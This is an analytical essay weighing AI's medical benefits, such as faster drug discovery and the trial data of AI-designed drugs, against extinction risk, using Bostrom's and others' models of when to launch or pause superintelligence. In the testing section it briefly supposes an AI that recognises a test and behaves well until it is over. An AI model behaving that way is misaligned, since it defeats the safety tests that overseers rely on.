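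Haggstrom also objects to Bostrom's calculations, partly because they leave out what people want for future generations and partly because Bostrom never asks for anyone's consent. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. At a minimum, he wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. To give it, people would have to know how likely the cures are and how likely AI is to kill everyone.

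## What limits the number of lives AI-accelerated medicine could save

The number of deaths AI could avert by speeding up a new medicine depends on the share of deaths the medicine can prevent, the share of patients it reaches, and how many years sooner it arrives. Amodei's essay and similar claims assume large values for all three. Most new treatments fail in development, and the successful ones take more than a decade to reach patients, so there is reason to assume smaller values.

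### From an idea to a patient

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then adjust it until it is potent and seems safe. Researchers test it in cells and animals. In a phase 1 trial, a few dozen people take the drug so doctors can find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to help patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the company may sell it. After that, the company has to manufacture the drug, and health systems have to pay for it and get it to patients.

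| Stage | Years | Share that succeeds | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 4.5 | 51% | Most of it |
| Cell and animal tests | 1 | 69% | Some of the tests |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% | Recruitment and paperwork |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% | Recruitment, choice of dose and patients |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% | Recruitment, choice of patients |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 91% | Writing and checking documents |
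| Whole path | 16 | 2.8% | |

The first two rows come from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports the model's durations. The later durations are averages for 2011–2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates beside them cover the same decade and come from BIO, an American industry group. Multiplying those rates gives the share of drugs entering phase 1 that reach the market, 7.9%. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives the same figure.

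The 16 years are slightly more than the usual estimate of 10 to 15. Paul and colleagues allowed only 6.5 years for the three trial phases, which gave a total of 13.5 years. Estimates of the success rate also vary. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) cite an industry benchmark of 10% in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*.

Cancer accounts for many of the lives that AI is promised to save, but cancer drugs are harder than average to develop. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a cancer drug spends 10.8 years in trials and has less than a 5% chance of getting through all three phases. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* finds that a single trial takes 3.9 years on average in the category that includes cancer, compared with 1.1 years for diseases of the eyes and ears.

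### What instant discovery would save

Suppose AI could find the right target and molecule in an afternoon. The table follows a project that begins in January 2027. In the last column, AI also halves the time that trials and regulatory review take.

| Milestone | Present pace | Instant discovery | Instant discovery, trials and review twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule ready for animal tests | 2031 | 2027 | 2027 |
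| Phase 1 begins | 2032 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Phase 2 begins | 2034 | 2030 | 2029 |
| Phase 3 begins | 2038 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Company applies for approval | 2041 | 2037 | 2032 |
| Regulator approves the drug | 2043 | 2038 | 2033 |
| Total years | 16 | 11.5 | 6.25 |

If AI made drug discovery instant, developing a new drug would take 28% less time, or a third less if the whole process would otherwise take 13.5 years. A patient who needs the drug before 2038 would not benefit.

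Faster discovery makes the same drugs available sooner, while a higher success rate in trials adds drugs that would otherwise have failed. Of 100 molecules that enter trials today, about eight reach the market. If the phase 2 success rate doubled to 58%, about 16 would. Over the 30 years after such projects begin, the eight drugs would each be available for 14 years, or 110 drug-years in total. Instant discovery would raise this total to 146, and the higher success rate would raise it to 220. Instant discovery adds more drug-years than the higher success rate only over periods shorter than about 20 years, which matters to people who are already old or ill.

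The history of the industry also suggests that finding molecules faster isn't enough. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, despite major advances in chemistry and genetics. They model drug discovery as a search for rare successes using imperfect tests, and find that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the results in patients by 0.1 can improve discovery as much as testing ten or a hundred times as many molecules. An AI that could predict which mouse results will hold in people would therefore be far more valuable than one that designs a million molecules for a misleading mouse test.

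In an essay for the OECD, Szalay likewise expects AI to help mainly by reducing the number of drugs that fail in trials, since trials will always be necessary.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues made the first systematic count, searching the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and finding 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with phase 1 results had succeeded, but only four of the ten with phase 2 results. The phase 1 rate of about 87% is well above the industry's average. The phase 2 rate of 40% is very uncertain, because results from ten drugs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

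Phase 1 trials mostly test the molecule, while phase 2 trials test the theory that changing the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing molecules with suitable drug-like properties but hasn't yet made theories about disease more reliable. The phase 1 advantage may also reflect the projects AI companies chose. According to critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, most have worked on familiar targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the molecule.

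A newer comparison partly addresses this by matching companies of similar size. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a phase 1 success rate of 75% over three years, substantially higher than other programmes at such companies. In phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI programmes had completed phase 3 to compare. The sample is small, and industry-wide success rates haven't changed.

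Even so, an improvement in phase 1 alone would be useful. If the phase 1 success rate rose from 52% to 75% everywhere and the later rates stayed the same, 11% of the drugs that enter trials would reach the market instead of 8%.

The strongest single result concerns rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Most patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months. Traditional methods would have taken three to four years, according to Singh (2026) in *AI in drug discovery*, so AI saved roughly two years.

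The phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial as designed to test safety and mentions rare cases of liver toxicity. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this amount rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also too short to find out whether the drug keeps people alive. The next step is a 52-week phase 3 trial in China, according to PharmaVoice.

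Other AI projects have failed. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) mentions a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that didn't get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds disappointments at Recursion, Exscientia and BenevolentAI. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that Schrödinger stopped developing a drug in 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. Most drugs fail, so these cases don't show that AI makes drugs worse.

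As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda tested in nearly 3,000 patients. About 70% had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date. But Nimbus, the company that discovered the molecule, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people dispute whether AI discovered it. Because psoriasis kills very few people, approval would also be poor evidence about lives saved, though it would be good evidence about drug design.

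China has already conditionally approved mprosevir, a Covid drug that Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* describes as AI-assisted. A chemical screening method reduced 49 billion compounds to just over 100. AI then picked nine for testing, and six worked well. AI also helped refine the chosen molecule, and the scientists say it saved them a lot of laboratory work. Getting from the first candidate to the end of the trials took three and a half years.

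### Whether AI made the difference

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Amodei suggested it might offer a new way to edit genes. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and found a promising candidate after about 21 hours. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, but nobody has yet established what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, outside experts called the finding early and incremental.

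Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years and had shared unpublished results with Claude while using it for their work. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication. NDTV reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

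An estimate of lives saved depends less on how original Claude's reasoning was than on when people would have made the discovery without it. If Mestre's team was about to publish, Claude brought the discovery forward by months at most, even if it worked independently. A list of discoveries made with AI is therefore weak evidence of how many years sooner they came.

### How far intelligence can get around the limits

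Amodei argues that slow experiments, scarce data and restrictive laws limit progress mainly in the short run, because intelligence can be used to work around them. He envisions AI directing experiments and inventing tools for measuring what happens inside cells, much as human biologists do, as well as analysing existing data.

He also blames weak drugs for much of the length of trials. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it is worth taking. A standard calculation of trial size supports this. If 20% of untreated patients die during a trial, researchers need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers the death rate to 18%, but about 400 if the drug lowers it to 10%.

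*An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compares cancer drugs for patients with a particular biological marker to other cancer drugs. The targeted drugs spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, and the others 93.5 months. Better measurement may explain part of this gap, because it lets doctors choose the patients a drug is likely to help. But the comparison covers only approved drugs, and companies may have developed targeted drugs for diseases that were easier to treat.

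Amodei's favourite example is the Covid vaccines. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* finds that the fastest of these took eight months in clinical development, compared with a median of 7.3 years for medicines against infections. But governments paid for much of the work in advance, and the virus was so common that enough trial volunteers caught it within months to show that the vaccines worked. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia ten years from now can't produce results that quickly, however well the drug works.

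Critics with experience in drug discovery doubt that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog In the Pipeline, has long argued that the expensive failures happen in clinical trials, when a target turns out not to matter in people or a drug has unforeseen toxic effects. Faster chemistry does little to prevent either problem. Models can learn only from existing data, and much of the data they would need on human biology is missing or unreliable.

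Amodei can reply that an AI able to run its own experiments would collect the missing data. The disagreement is then about whether cells, animals or simulations could predict how people respond to drugs. If they could, AI could learn from millions of cheap experiments, and fewer drugs would fail. If not, AI would have to learn from human trials. The phase 2 results so far fit Lowe's view better, but most of those projects began with much weaker AI than Amodei has in mind.

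Ageing is the most difficult case, and the largest benefits in Jones's model depend on it. If a drug immediately halved the death rate of 70-year-olds from 2% to 1% a year, a trial of about 4,600 people could detect the effect in a year. If a drug instead slowed ageing by half, the death rate would double every 16 years rather than every eight. The treated group's death rate would be only 4% lower than the other group's after one year, and 35% lower after ten. A blood test that reliably predicted later deaths could shorten the trial, but researchers would first have to follow people for a long time to prove that the test works.

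### Why the slowest step matters most

Jones and Tonetti's weak links apply directly to medicine, since a drug needs every stage and a fast one can't make up for a slow one. If a share s of the total time becomes k times faster, the whole path becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. Discovery takes 28% of the 16 years, so even with an infinite k, drugs would arrive only 1.4 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the whole path would have to take 1.6 years, less than phase 1 takes now.

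This formula measures how long one drug takes to develop, not how many drugs arrive each year. Amodei thinks that development could shrink to about a year per drug and that AI could develop many drugs in parallel. With enough parallel projects, a lot of progress could arrive at once after a delay. The delay matters most when each project depends on the last one's results in patients. If a drug takes 11.5 years, nobody can use its results to improve a second drug within Amodei's decade, whereas one year per drug leaves time for up to ten rounds.

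Running more projects in parallel also requires more patients. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), by an executive of IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers, reports that enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. Trials of ten times as many promising molecules would compete for the same volunteers and hospitals. For rare diseases, there may not be enough patients however much drug makers spend.

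AI hasn't yet made the whole process faster. The same article puts clinical development at 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Part of the increase came from idle time between trials, which grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). AI could shorten these gaps by preparing documents earlier or helping companies decide sooner what to test next.

Several companies already claim that AI saves them a lot of time on documents. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites Novo Nordisk's claim that AI cut the time for certain trial documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, but nobody has independently replicated any of the savings it lists. Finishing a report takes 83 days on average after the data are complete, so writing the reports for all three phases instantly would save only about eight months out of 16 years.

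### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Regulators can shorten some of the steps that AI can't. In June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers for selected drugs, aiming to reach a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. This would cut the total development time for those drugs by about 5%. In April 2025, the FDA had also announced plans to replace some animal tests with computer models and human cells, which affects a stage that takes about a year.

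The FDA also began to set rules for AI. Singh describes draft guidance from January 2025 on how companies should show that an AI model is credible when they use its results to support an application. The guidance doesn't cover early discovery, where the agency has left companies free to use AI as they like. In December 2025, the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. Neither the guidance nor the tool removes the need to test a drug in patients and wait for the results.

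A bigger change would be to accept earlier signs of success, as the FDA already does in its accelerated approval programme. For example, a company can show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours before it knows whether patients live longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval complete clinical development about three years sooner. Other fast-track schemes seem to have a smaller effect. In *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, rare-disease drugs that received special help from the FDA took 7.2 years, compared with 8.2 for the rest. Since the agency picks promising drugs for these programmes, some would have been faster anyway.

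Approving cancer drugs earlier, on evidence that they shrink tumours, can also reduce the number of lives saved per drug, because some of these drugs don't help patients live longer. Drugs then arrive years sooner but prevent a smaller share of deaths on average.

### Medicines that exist but don't reach patients

Many people die of conditions that doctors already know how to treat. In a 2018 study in The Lancet, Margaret Kruk and colleagues estimated that good health care could have prevented 8.6 million deaths in poor and middle-income countries in 2016, roughly 15% of all deaths in the world that year. About 3.6 million of those who died didn't get care, and the other five million got care too poor to save them.

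A new drug would do little for most people who haven't benefited from existing ones. The Covid vaccines are the best example of fast development, but two years after the first vaccinations, only about a quarter of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

AI could save lives without discovering new treatments, for instance by supporting nurses where there are no doctors or by catching wrong diagnoses. Some new drugs are also easier to deliver, such as an injection given twice a year instead of a daily pill. But staff, clinics and money would still be scarce. An AI can also give good medical advice without being capable of endangering humanity, so a comparison with extinction risk should count part of this benefit in the baseline, meaning what would happen without AI that dangerous.

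### Putting the limits into the arithmetic

The claim that AI will almost eliminate cancer for every patient ten years sooner implies that AI would avert 95 million deaths. The table keeps the baseline of ten million cancer deaths a year and changes the claim's other assumptions one at a time. If AI makes only discovery instantaneous, the medicine arrives 4.5 years sooner instead of ten. If AI also halves the time for trials and review, the medicine arrives 9.75 years sooner.

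| Assumption | Share preventable | Share reached | Years sooner | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 95% | 100% | 10 | 95 million |
| AI speeds up only discovery | 95% | 100% | 4.5 | 43 million |
| Only half of patients get the medicine | 95% | 50% | 4.5 | 21 million |
| The medicine prevents only a fifth of deaths | 20% | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 million |
| Trials and review also take half as long | 20% | 50% | 9.75 | 9.8 million |

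The fourth row shows less than a twentieth as many deaths averted as the first, although it still assumes that AI finds a working drug at once. Faster trials then more than double the number. These rows count only the deaths averted by getting a drug sooner. If AI found a cure that human researchers would never have found, the total would keep growing every year.

The same limits lower the break-even risk in Jones's second model. The next table assumes γ = 2, growth of 2% a year and that all the danger comes at the start. An immediate 10% fall in mortality justifies a risk of 5.2%, as before. The other columns delay the benefit by 11.5 years, which is how long the path takes with instant discovery. The last column also assumes that ordinary research achieves the same fall in mortality after 16 years.

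| Fall in mortality | At once | After 11.5 years | After 11.5 years, half of people reached | After 11.5 years instead of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 25.8% | 21.8% | 12.2% | 1.8% |
| 10% lower | 5.2% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

Delay and limited delivery matter much less here than the last column's assumption that human researchers would have found the same treatments only 4.5 years later.

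## The value of having AI at all and the value of having it sooner

The benefit of using AI to develop a treatment is only the years by which the treatment arrives sooner, and the same reasoning applies to AI as a whole. People who decline to use a dangerous AI this year can still use it next year or in ten years, when it may be safer, so they lose only the benefits they would have had in the meantime.

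In Jones's second model with γ = 2, an AI that halves mortality and raises growth to 10% increases the value of the future from 325 to 458, enough to justify an extinction risk of up to 29%. If people start using the same AI a year later, the value is 455, so the delay loses 3 of the 133 that AI adds. If the extinction risk is 10% today, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about half a percentage point.

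The 29% is the right limit on extinction risk only if the alternative is never to use AI. Someone who accepts a 10% risk because it is below 29% may be passing up the chance to launch more safely later while giving up very little.

### Now, later or never

Bostrom models both choices, counting only people alive today and measuring outcomes in their remaining years of life. Without superintelligence, he gives them 40 more years on average, roughly the gap between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk in this go/no-go model is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

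In his timing model, people choose when to launch the AI. Until then, they die at a rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. The extinction probability starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years of safety research. If it falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105.

To find the best launch date, suppose the risk currently stands at p and people consider waiting one more year. The risk would fall by about r × p, which saves that share of everyone's 1,400 years. But a share m₀ of people would die during the year and lose the (1 − p) × 1,400 years they could have expected from an immediate launch. The wait also gives people about one more year of ordinary life. The gain and the loss are equal when

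r × p × 1,400 = m₀ × (1 − p) × 1,400 − 1.

Dividing by 1,400 turns the last term into m₁, and solving for p gives

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

In the model, people should wait while the risk is above p* and launch once it has fallen that far. If the risk starts at p₀, this takes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years.

If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold p* is 18.6%. People should therefore launch at once if the risk starts below about 19%, and wait 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In the second case, they would live another 700 years on average with an immediate launch and 910 if they waited. Under the go/no-go model, an immediate launch would be justified because 700 is far more than the 40 years they could expect without AI, but that model doesn't include the option of waiting.

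The starting risk affects how long people wait but not the risk they finally accept. If the risk starts at 80%, they wait 13.8 years and still launch at 18.6%. Faster safety progress lowers the risk they accept, to 3.4% if researchers halve the risk every year. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people launch at any risk below 69%, because waiting reduces it so little.

The longest waits therefore come with fairly slow progress. For a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero with progress of 1% a year, 9.4 years with 10%, 3.9 years with 50% and 1.7 years with 90%. One entry in Bostrom's table of waiting times is wrong, as a reader pointed out in the comments. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table lists 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

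### How much depends on living for 1,400 years

The next table applies the same formulas to other lifespans, with safety progress of 10% a year. Bostrom considers 60 remaining years, for a scenario in which medicine improves but ageing continues. The 115 years correspond to Amodei's prediction that people will live to 150.

| Years left after a successful launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Launch at once if risk is below | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
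|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 6.4% | 19.5 years |
| 115 | 65% | 12.5% | 13.2 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 19.2% | 9.1 years |

Some readers objected that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary and that people might live far longer, but longer lives would hardly change the best time to launch. Even an endless life wouldn't justify launching at a risk of 20%, because people who wait a year will probably still get it. Shorter lifespans make much more difference. If AI adds only 20 years of life, people should wait twice as long as in Bostrom's main case, until the risk is about a third as high.

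### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds a discount rate, a higher quality of life after launch, and risk aversion. The table shows how each addition changes the results when safety progress is 10% a year. The waiting times come from his paper, and the break-even risks are calculated from his formulas.

| Model | Break-even risk, now or never | Wait at 20% starting risk | Wait at 50% | Wait at 80% |
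|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And risk aversion (γ = 0.26) | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At a 3% discount rate, the 40 ordinary years shrink to 18.2 and the 1,400 years with AI shrink to 32.6, so AI offers less than twice as much life instead of 35 times as much. The break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%. The best waiting times change much less. For a starting risk of 50%, discounting adds only two years to the wait, but if the choice is between launching immediately and never, it changes the answer from launching to not launching.

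The better life is after launch, the more impatient people are to launch. If it is good enough, it reverses the effect of discounting. When life after launch is ten times as good, a 3% discount rate raises the highest risk at which people should launch immediately from 19% to 32%, because each year of waiting postpones a much better life. This threshold can't rise above 34%, however good that life becomes.

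Discounting also makes it important how soon medical progress lowers mortality after launch. Bostrom's model assumes that mortality falls on launch day. If it fell ten years later, the break-even risk with a 3% discount rate and no change in quality of life would drop from 44% to 31%. The best wait before launch, at a starting risk of 50%, would grow from 11.3 to 14.6 years.

### Risk aversion over years of life

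The γ in the last row of the table applies to remaining quality-adjusted life-years, not to consumption. If x is the discounted number of QALYs a person has left, Bostrom's utility function is

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

He takes a range of 0.15 to 0.35 for γ from research on how people value different lengths of life. An alternative function, in which people become more cautious as the stakes grow, gives broadly similar waiting times.

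Without discounting or a change in quality, the go/no-go break-even risk falls sharply as γ rises, from 93% for γ = 0.26 to 83% for 0.5, 30% for 0.9 and 3.5% for 0.99. Utility is the logarithm of x when γ = 1 and −1/x when γ = 2. Both fall to minus infinity as x approaches zero, which makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no finite benefit could justify even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it.

This rules out launching AI today, but also surgery and crossing the road, so nobody can hold such preferences consistently. In Jones's function, γ can exceed 1 without this problem because it applies to consumption and death has a utility of zero.

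The absolute ban also depends on counting only future years. If people judge their whole lives, someone who dies today at 30 has had 30 years rather than none. The same gamble then gives a life of either 30 or 1,430 years, compared with 70 years without AI. The break-even risk is 78% for γ = 1 and 42% for γ = 2.

Haggstrom's guess that most people would refuse a 1% risk of dying for the chance to live to 1,000 implies a γ of about 0.997 in Bostrom's function, far above the range from the health research. His guess may be wrong, or preferences about ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to how people would choose between decades and centuries of life.

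### The death rate that makes waiting expensive

Bostrom's timing model uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which would mean 205 million deaths among today's 8.2 billion people in the first year of waiting. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population, so the model overstates the first year's deaths by a factor of more than three.

The two numbers are compatible because most people are fairly young. They have about 40 years left on average, but few will die next year and many will die several decades from now. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average but puts too many of the deaths in the early years. This doesn't affect the 97%, which depends only on the average, but it makes short delays look much more harmful than they are.

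Bostrom doesn't compare the two numbers. His critics have mostly objected to the paper's ethics, including its neglect of future generations, and to its assumption that only superintelligence could greatly extend life.

A simple correction starts the death rate at 0.76% and raises it by 3.7% a year as today's population ages, which still gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. The same rule for p* holds, but m₀ is now the death rate at the time of the decision. The table again assumes safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting.

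| Starting risk | Best wait, deaths at 2.5% a year | Best wait, deaths rising from 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 8.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18.2 years |

With the correction, people should launch at once only if the risk is below about 6%, rather than below 19%. The change matters most for moderate risks. At a 20% risk, the recommended wait increases from eight months to more than eight years.

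Bostrom's other additions reduce the effect of the correction but don't eliminate it. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the best wait at a starting risk of 50% rises from 6.7 to 10 years. The correction also affects the go/no-go model once people discount the future, because more of their ordinary years come early. At a 3% discount rate, with no change in quality of life, the break-even risk falls from 44% to 35%.

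Waiting somewhat too long also reduces life expectancy fairly little. A reader of Bostrom's paper calculated that with a starting extinction risk of 20%, people could wait 11 years and lose only a tenth of their life expectancy, even if 2.5% of them died each year. By then the risk would be about 6%.

### Pausing once the system exists

The calculations so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn fastest just after building the dangerous system, because they could examine it directly and use it to help with the research. He divides the time after that point into four phases, in which researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year from then on.

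The first two phases together take 1.3 years and cut the risk almost in half. If the system is available today and the starting risk is 50%, Bostrom finds that people should pause for 1.3 years when the third phase cuts the risk by 5% a year, and for 4.1 years when it cuts the risk by 10% a year.

Many of his other results are also exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which progress slows down. The recommended pause therefore depends largely on how long he assumes each phase lasts. He offers these lengths as plausible illustrations, without evidence from AI research.

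If people can also speed up the work before the system exists, doing so is often optimal in the model. Suppose the starting risk is 50%, the system would normally arrive in five years, and safety would improve by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This is the basis of Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards the capability and slow down before full deployment.

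The advice depends on researchers making the same rapid progress after a rushed start. In the example, skipping the five years means beginning the pause with a risk of 50% instead of 39%. In the model, the next 1.3 years would still halve that risk. If researchers need the five years to develop methods for studying the finished system, rushing would slow their progress during the pause.

Better medicine before the launch would mean fewer deaths during a pause. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality has already fallen to the level of a healthy 20-year-old. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause is almost 15 years. A narrow medical AI of the kind Jones describes could therefore weaken the case for launching a more dangerous system early. Bostrom thinks a large fall in mortality just before that launch is unlikely,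 partly because clinical trials take a long time.

### Waiting to find out

People can also learn how dangerous a system is by waiting. In Bostrom's model of testing, the risk at the start is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

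With testing, people launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing never raises expected utility by more than 3.6%, partly because he assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often, which might not hold for an AI that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over.

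A 2023 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman gives a more general reason for caution. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may cause irreversible damage, and society gradually learns whether it will. Adopting it more slowly at first can be best, because people can expand its use later but can't undo a disaster. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can make slower adoption better. In the growth models from earlier sections, by contrast, faster growth always makes people willing to accept more risk.

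The value of information depends on what people can do with it. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and waiting a year would let researchers look for it. With Bostrom's death rate, the wait is worthwhile if it gives them about a one-in-ten chance of finding and fixing the flaw.

If they could find the flaw but never fix it, a year's delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if they were certain to find it. The discovery would save people's 40 ordinary years in the one case out of five where the flaw exists, but the delay would deprive some people of 1,400 years in the other four. At the actual death rate, the year's gains and losses would be roughly equal. This result counts only the life-years of people alive today. Anyone who also cares whether humanity survives would value the discovery far more.

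### Counting humanity's survival or income instead

Bostrom also cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder, which weighs the danger from launching superintelligence against the danger of staying in a world without it. Its aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, so ordinary deaths don't count. If x is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, the best moment to launch comes when the extinction risk from AI has fallen to

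p* = x/(x + r).

This is Bostrom's formula with x in place of m₀ and with m₁ set to zero. The two models give different answers because an individual is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is. If x is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% each year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 0.9%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes almost 38 years, compared with a wait of 9.4 years in Bostrom's model.

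If a government valued its own survival as Binder's model values humanity's, and expected a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed, for instance in a war, it would launch the AI once the risk fell to 8.7%. Safety research could then backfire by making the AI just safe enough for that government to launch, decades before the risk became acceptable for humanity.

Houlden adds a pause to Jones's first model, where the main benefit is income. Growth is 30% a year while people use the AI and 2% before and after, but using it carries an extinction risk of 1% a year. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. Across the cases Houlden considers, the pause's effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.3%. The pause helps only when γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

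Houlden also lets people choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, not pausing was the best choice for higher values of γ. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction saying that the code had found local rather than global optima, and that with new code, pausing is the best choice in more cases.

A separate calculation with Houlden's assumptions supports the correction. With γ = 2, a discount rate of 2% and risk that falls by 10% a year, running the AI immediately raises the value of the future by 1.2% compared with never using it, while pausing for about 14 years first raises it by 2.2%. People with a high γ gain little from getting rich sooner, so they have little reason to accept the danger while it is still falling.

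### What an extra year or two would have to achieve

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown of an extra year or two in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Bostrom's model can be used to calculate how much such a delay would have to lower the extinction risk to be worthwhile for people alive today. The table shows the required reduction in percentage points, without discounting, for the 2.5% death rate Bostrom uses and for the actual rate of 0.76%.

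| Starting risk | One year, 2.5% | Two years, 2.5% | One year, 0.76% | Two years, 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | Impossible | 0.7 | Impossible |
| 5% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
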